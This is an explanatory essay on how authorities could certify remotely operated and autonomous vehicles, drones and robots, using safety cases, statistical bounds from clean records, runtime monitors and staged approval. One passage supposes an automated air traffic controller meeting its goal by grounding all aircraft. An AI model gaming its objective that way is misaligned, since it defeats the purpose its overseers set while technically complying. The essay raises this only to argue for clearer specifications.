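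Anyone using incident records as evidence for certification should also consider who compiled them. Three days after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo wrote that the backlog had "in some cases" led to delays that contributed to congestion. This was true, but it left out the ambulance, the blocked firefighters and the 63 retrievals, which the summary of the city hearing mentioned. In the Nogales case, investigators had the drone's recorded data but could not obtain the details of a proposed design change from the manufacturer or the agency. The public record of the Wuhan outage contains neither such data nor a full company account.

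The definitions also need to be fixed beforehand. If a car waits two minutes in a traffic lane for an answer, the company might record a successful request for help, while the ambulance crew behind it would record an obstruction. The authority could require companies to report every stop in a live lane that lasts longer than a set time, with its cause, its duration and what ended it.

Injuries alone would be a poor measure of safety. None of the three incidents is known to have seriously injured anyone, but this is partly because the drone missed a house, by less than 100 yards, and the passenger on the ring road decided not to open his door.

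## Combining the evidence into a case for approval

A company seeking approval for the roadworks car might give the authority a hazard analysis, a proof, simulation results, operator trials and a record of incidents. None of these is enough by itself. A safety case connects them by starting with one claim about the whole system, dividing it into smaller claims and giving the evidence for each. It also lists what the company still has to assume, and an assessor should probably read that list first.

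### A safety case for the roadworks

The main claim has to state where and how the car will operate. Brettin and colleagues quote BSI Flex 1886, which calls defining these conditions "a critical part of the safety case". The guide also requires enough automation to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails, and warns that simply braking straight ahead is often not a low-risk response.

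Suppose the company claims that when a remote operator guides the car through a coned-off city lane in daylight at up to 10 km/h, the car seriously injures someone less than once in a million passages, including those in which something fails. At 1,000 passages a day, that is less than one serious injury every 2.7 years. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and the authority would have to decide what rate is acceptable.

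| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the company still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Link loss: the car stops safely wherever guidance is late, old or missing | Proof that permission to move expires; track tests that cut guidance at every metre | Real sites resemble the test layouts, and drivers behind have room to stop |
| Operator failure: a mistaken, sleeping or absent operator cannot make the car hit anyone | Proof that allows the operator to do anything the controls permit; trials in which operators approve blocked paths | The car's sensors recognise workers who are crouching or partly hidden |
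| Automation failure: a separate system stops the car if the main automation fails | Fault injection in simulation and on the track | The two systems have no undiscovered fault in common |
| Combinations: no single event disables every protection, and a stalled car can wait safely | Common-cause analysis; fleet simulation; a control-room drill | No surge in service is larger than the one in the drill |

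The link, the operator and the automation can fail in seven combinations. Once the link is completely lost, the operator's condition no longer affects the car, so five distinct cases remain. Two are especially demanding. If the link and the main automation both fail, only the separate system can stop the car, so it needs its own power and sensors. If the operator and the automation both fail while the link still works, valid commands keep arriving, so the separate system must respond to what is in front of the car.

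The assessor should also look for reasons why each claim might be false. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes Assurance 2.0, an approach that calls these reasons "defeaters" and requires the safety case to address them explicitly. One defeater for the claim in the first row is that the company tested the fallback only with a fully powered car. The Nogales drone's lost-link procedure had worked on earlier occasions, but it did not help once the engine had stopped.

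### When three methods disagree

Different methods can also give different answers to the same question. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) used model checking, simulation and physical trials to find out how often a robot successfully hands an object to a person. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and checks whether the person is looking at it, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It should let go only if all three are true. The researchers required a success rate of 95% for factory use and 60% for laboratory use.

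The model checker calculated a success rate of almost 100%, but 20 of 100 simulated handovers failed, mostly because the simulated robot dropped the object. The researchers then had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. Finally, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two of the failures, missed a gentle pull in seven and lost track of the object's position in three.

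To correct the simulator, the researchers replaced placeholder values for properties such as weight and joint strength. They also let the simulated person pull more gently, adjusting the minimum force by trial and error until the sensor missed about as many pulls as in the real trials. The new success rate was 87.8% (439 of 500 runs).

The formal model needed several corrections:

| Version of the formal model | Calculated success rate |
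|---|---|
| Guessed sensor error rates | Almost 100% |
| Measured sensor error rates | Almost 100% |
| Each sensor gives one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| The robot also drops the object 2% of the time | 88.2% |
| The control software also crashes 0.2% of the time | 88.0% |

Adding the measured error rates to the model made no difference at first because the modelled robot could keep taking readings for 100 seconds, so a correct reading soon followed a wrong one. But the researchers had measured errors per handover, while the model applied the rate to each reading. A company would make the same kind of mistake if it entered its operators' error rate per shift into a model that required the rate per request.

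The software crash appeared once in the 500 simulated runs and never in the physical trials. A fault that occurs once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 trials, so the simulation revealed a crash that the trials with volunteers were likely to miss.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had fitted both models to the same 100 trials. Those trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 80% and 93%, which is enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory target and misses the factory one. To test the corrected models, the researchers would have had to predict the results of new trials before running them.

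The combined evidence is weakest for the safety requirement that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked with robots, and all ten practised until they succeeded three times in a row. They were ready in every trial, so the trials never tested this requirement. The researchers could not measure how often the sensors mistake an unready person for a ready one, so they set that rate to zero in the formal model. In model checking, the robot then always met the requirement. In the roadworks case, a company could make the same error by running its trials with attentive operators and then assuming in its model that operators are always attentive.

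### How much a clean record shows

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a system that fails that often would pass all 300 about one time in 20. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

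Showing through testing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, would require three billion hours without one. Testing only the emergency itself reduces the testing needed, but not enough. Showing that crews fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies would take 30,000 trials without a failure. That would require 60,000 pilots, because the same emergency can surprise each two-pilot crew only once. The trials would also cover only one emergency in one version of the cockpit. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so a manufacturer that improved a warning halfway through would have to restart the count.

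Machines are much easier to test this often. Ten cars that each brake for a dummy once a minute would complete 30,000 trials in 50 hours. Suppose a worker steps in front of the car once in 1,000 passages and the car fails to stop less than once in 10,000 times. It would then hit a worker less than once in ten million passages, even if the operator never helped. That is less than a tenth of the risk the main claim allows. But the trials have to vary the dummy's clothing, position and speed, along with the light and the layout of the cones, because repeating one easy stop 30,000 times would provide almost no evidence of whether the car would stop for a worker crouching behind a van.

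For driving in general, even machines take too long to test. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Strigini says this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph.

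Evidence from before the road tests can reduce that number. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case compatible with what the assessor believes. Here the worst case is a 90% chance that the cars are exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that they just miss the target. Cars that just miss it would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with over 99% for the safer cars. Driving that far without a death therefore raises the odds that the cars meet the target from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

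The reduction in required miles depends on the initial confidence. If the assessor starts at 50% instead of 90%, the same calculation requires 273 million miles, almost as many as before. The company therefore has to justify the 90% with its hazard analysis, proofs and track tests.

The UK's nuclear regulator asks for two lines of argument, one about how well the developers worked and another based on independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this more realistic than the approach of Western aviation regulators, who do not require statistical evidence about software design faults. They acknowledge that nuclear systems usually have less demanding targets, because each is only one of several layers of protection. The company could use the same approach for the roadworks car, since the car's emergency stop has a target that the company can test.

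### Checking the assumptions in service

Some of the assumptions remaining in the safety case could become false after approval. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system check during operation whether it is still within the limits it was approved for. The design contains a "safety model", which records the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a "self model", which describes how each component should behave. If a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the system can detect the fault and ignore the sensor or alert an operator, but incorrect data sent at the expected rate is harder to detect.

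At the roadworks, the company could monitor four assumptions:

| Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's picture is recent | Age of the frame behind each command | Permission expires and the car stops |
| The car can stop safely all the way through | Onboard sensors scan the space ahead and behind before entry and throughout the passage | The car stays out, or stops while it still has room |
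| Operators can answer promptly | Waiting time across the fleet | No more cars enter roadworks until the queue shortens |
| The site resembles those in the tests | Lane width, cone spacing and traffic speed | The car takes another route |

A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Salako and Muhammad show that records that count both kinds of error together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", assessors could not tell how many were missed dangers. At the roadworks, a missed danger could kill a worker, while a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision, so the company has to estimate the two rates separately.

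Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so it can be hard to tell whether the intervention was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the likely outcome from sensor data recorded before the car braked, and the result depends on their model of how the worker would have moved. The company should therefore keep the raw data for every intervention, including those that seem obviously right.

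Bishop and colleagues warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for statistical evidence about the whole car, since its effectiveness with one car may not carry over to another. A monitor also checks only the assumptions that someone has written down. Fisher, Collins and colleagues criticise certification methods that assume a finite set of hazards, all known in advance, but a safety model taken from an incomplete safety case would have the same gaps as that case.

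### Approval in stages

Some uncertainty remains until the system enters service. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only large-scale deployment can produce enough data to be confident that a self-driving car is safe, but a company should not deploy it on a large scale without that confidence. The usual solution is to start with a small fleet. To calculate how quickly the fleet can then grow, Bishop and colleagues find its "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving for which the risk of an accident stays below an agreed limit.

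A simple version of the calculation starts with *θ*, the assessor's initial confidence that the design has no fault that could cause a serious accident. If there is such a fault, let *p* be the chance that it causes an accident in any given mile. After *n* clean miles, the chance of an accident in the next *m* miles is

(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know *p* and uses whichever value gives the highest risk. That value is moderate, because a fault with a high *p* would probably have caused an accident already and one with a low *p* probably won't cause one soon. If *θ* is 90%, the risk is at most 2.6% over the next *n* miles and at most 7.3% over the next 10*n* miles.

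Suppose 20 cars have driven a million clean miles in a year and the authority accepts the 2.6% risk. The company may then drive another million miles, which would take the same 20 cars a year but 200 cars about five weeks. The authority can therefore control the risk by limiting fleet size, and review the evidence before each expansion.

This method does not justify the first mile of driving on public roads. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the highest risk over the next *n* miles rises from 2.6% to 17%. Pedestrians and other drivers share that risk without having agreed to it, so the company needs good evidence before it deploys even a small fleet.

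A clean record may also lose its value when conditions change. Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, as Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. A clean record in Phoenix is little evidence of how the cars will handle fog in San Francisco. Brettin and colleagues summarise a procedure for adding a new region to a remote-driving service. The company studies the region's roads, predicts how often the link will fail there, and checks that the network, vehicles and operators are ready. If conditions later change, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until the company has reassessed them.

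Growth can create new failures. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts before they overwhelmed its staff in San Francisco, and the company's outside audit would have revealed the problem only if it had covered a surge in requests. An authority should therefore require a drill with as many simulated cars as the company wants to operate next, because 20 cars could not produce the queue that 1,000 might.

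*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting the authority revise its approval throughout a system's life. The authority would approve particular uses in particular settings, and widen or narrow the list as evidence arrived. The paper compares this with drug trials, in which regulators first allow limited use under close supervision. Testing would start in the laboratory, continue in difficult but controlled real settings, and end with supervised service. The designers might have to return to an earlier stage if testing produced a surprise.

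The example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot when it loses its link, and might land on a delivery robot. A model checker calculates the chance of a successful delivery from the probabilities of losing the link and getting it back. If these probabilities are equal, the drone succeeds at least 93% of the time. That would be much too low for flights over people, but the model is only a simple grid meant to show which conditions matter. The designers might allow flights only where the probability of losing the link is below 15%, which could permit flights in suburbs but not in city centres.

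The designers could instead make the drone fly between rooftops where it can land safely, crossing only when the way is clear. It then succeeds however unreliable the link is, although it may wait a long time on a roof. As in Brettin and colleagues' argument for cars, the permitted area then depends on where the fallback works rather than on signal quality.

For the roadworks car, the first approval might cover ten sites in daylight, with an employee in the car who can brake. The next could cover the same sites without the employee, and a later one could add night work. Each step changes one condition, so if something goes wrong, the authority knows which change to investigate first because it is probably the cause.

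### Reactions, rules and principles

Authorities also have to define correct behaviour before anyone can verify it. In their 2020 framework for certifying autonomous systems, Fisher and colleagues divide a system's decisions into three layers and suggest what regulators could provide for each.

| Layer | What it covers | What regulators could provide | Example at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
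| Reactions | Immediate control in response to the surroundings | Standard interfaces between systems and their surroundings | Braking for a worker |
| Rules | Explicit requirements for normal situations | Rules in a logical form that software can check | Never entering without a safe place to stop |
| Principles | Situations where no rule fits, or where following a rule would cause harm | General principles and their order of priority | Deciding whether to cross a solid line to escape a runaway lorry |

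Dividing the decisions this way lets engineers choose a suitable verification method for each layer. They can test braking on a track and use a model checker for the entry rule. Principles are harder to verify. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone about to crash. Its operator should know that it is better to enter a prohibited but empty area and warn air traffic control than to obey the boundary and crash among people.

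Fisher and colleagues derive the requirements for software that takes over a person's job from the way authorities license people to do it. Examiners test physical skill, knowledge of the job and its regulations, and an understanding of which rules matter most. They take much else for granted, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive, and designers have to spell these out for software. Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to specify how busy the system will be, because an automated air traffic controller could otherwise prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. For a robotaxi company, this would mean stating how many cars may ask for help at once.

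The framework is mainly about software that replaces a person, so it doesn't fully deal with a person and a machine working together over a communications link. In the roadworks car, the remote operator makes most of the decisions that require principles. If the link fails, the car loses the operator's judgment when something has already gone wrong. Its fallback should therefore need only reactions and rules, and the designers have to settle any difficult choice in advance. The car should not enter a site where they can't do that.

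### Can anyone certify human performance?

Fisher and colleagues point out that designers rarely specify what they expect of human operators either, beyond assuming that trained people will behave professionally. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no current method connects the safety properties people want from a whole system to requirements engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. Specialists disagree about whether better methods could do this.

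Some people want the case for approval to include numerical estimates of human error. Human reliability analysis, which the nuclear industry uses in its risk studies, assigns a probability to each error and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or a poor display. Its supporters can argue that every approval already depends on such a number, even if nobody writes it down. For example, assuming that the operator always responds means setting the probability of failure to respond to zero. If the company writes "one in 100", others can at least challenge the figure and calculate what would follow if it were one in ten.

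The number is hard to estimate. Error rates from routine work are a poor guide to errors in a rare emergency, and reviews for the FAA found no reliable way to predict how pilots will behave. An invented figure could also make a weak safety case look rigorous. A safer approach is to work out how reliable the operator would have to be. In the earlier calculation for workers, the car met its target even if the operator never helped, so the company needed no figure for the operator's reliability. If the case held only with an operator who fails less than once in 10,000 times, the company would have to change the design.

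Others would rely on demonstrations in representative scenarios, as regulators do for cockpits and nuclear control rooms. This has the great advantage of showing what real people do with real equipment, including mistakes that no analyst thought of. Critics can reply that five successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Supporters may answer that these trials are meant to find design faults, not to measure rare errors, but then a pass cannot support a claim about rare errors.

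An applicant may also choose test scenarios that leave out the situation that later causes an accident. The authority could write some of the scenarios itself and keep them secret until the day of the test. This would make it harder for the applicant to train its operators just for the test, but the authority might overlook the same situation.

Resilience engineers, notably Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, argue that nobody can list all the right responses in advance, because people often keep systems safe by adapting to events that nobody foresaw. Fisher and colleagues mention an aircraft whose engine exploded, setting off many alerts that seemed unrelated. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. A test that rewarded only the prescribed response to each alert might have failed that pilot, and training for such a test could make operators worse at handling surprises.

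This is a serious objection, but an authority can't approve a system simply because its operators are adaptable. Without a definition of good adaptation, a company could describe any improvisation as resilience. When captains in the reduced-crew trials broke the 15-minute rule to help, they might have been adapting sensibly or bypassing a safeguard against grogginess, and a good outcome would not show which.

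The authority can instead check whether people have what they need to adapt. At the roadworks, that might mean a car that can wait safely for ten minutes, a second operator who is free to help, a phone line to the site manager and permission to depart from the script. Engineers and assessors can test each of these, including with an emergency the operators have never practised, but the tests wouldn't show that the next operator will make a good decision.

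The roadworks car can be designed so that a bad decision causes a delay rather than an injury, but an airliner can't stop in the air while someone works out the problem. If its pilots have to fly it by hand after the automation fails, the safety case depends on their succeeding, and the authority has to judge, without the data to prove it, whether they will.
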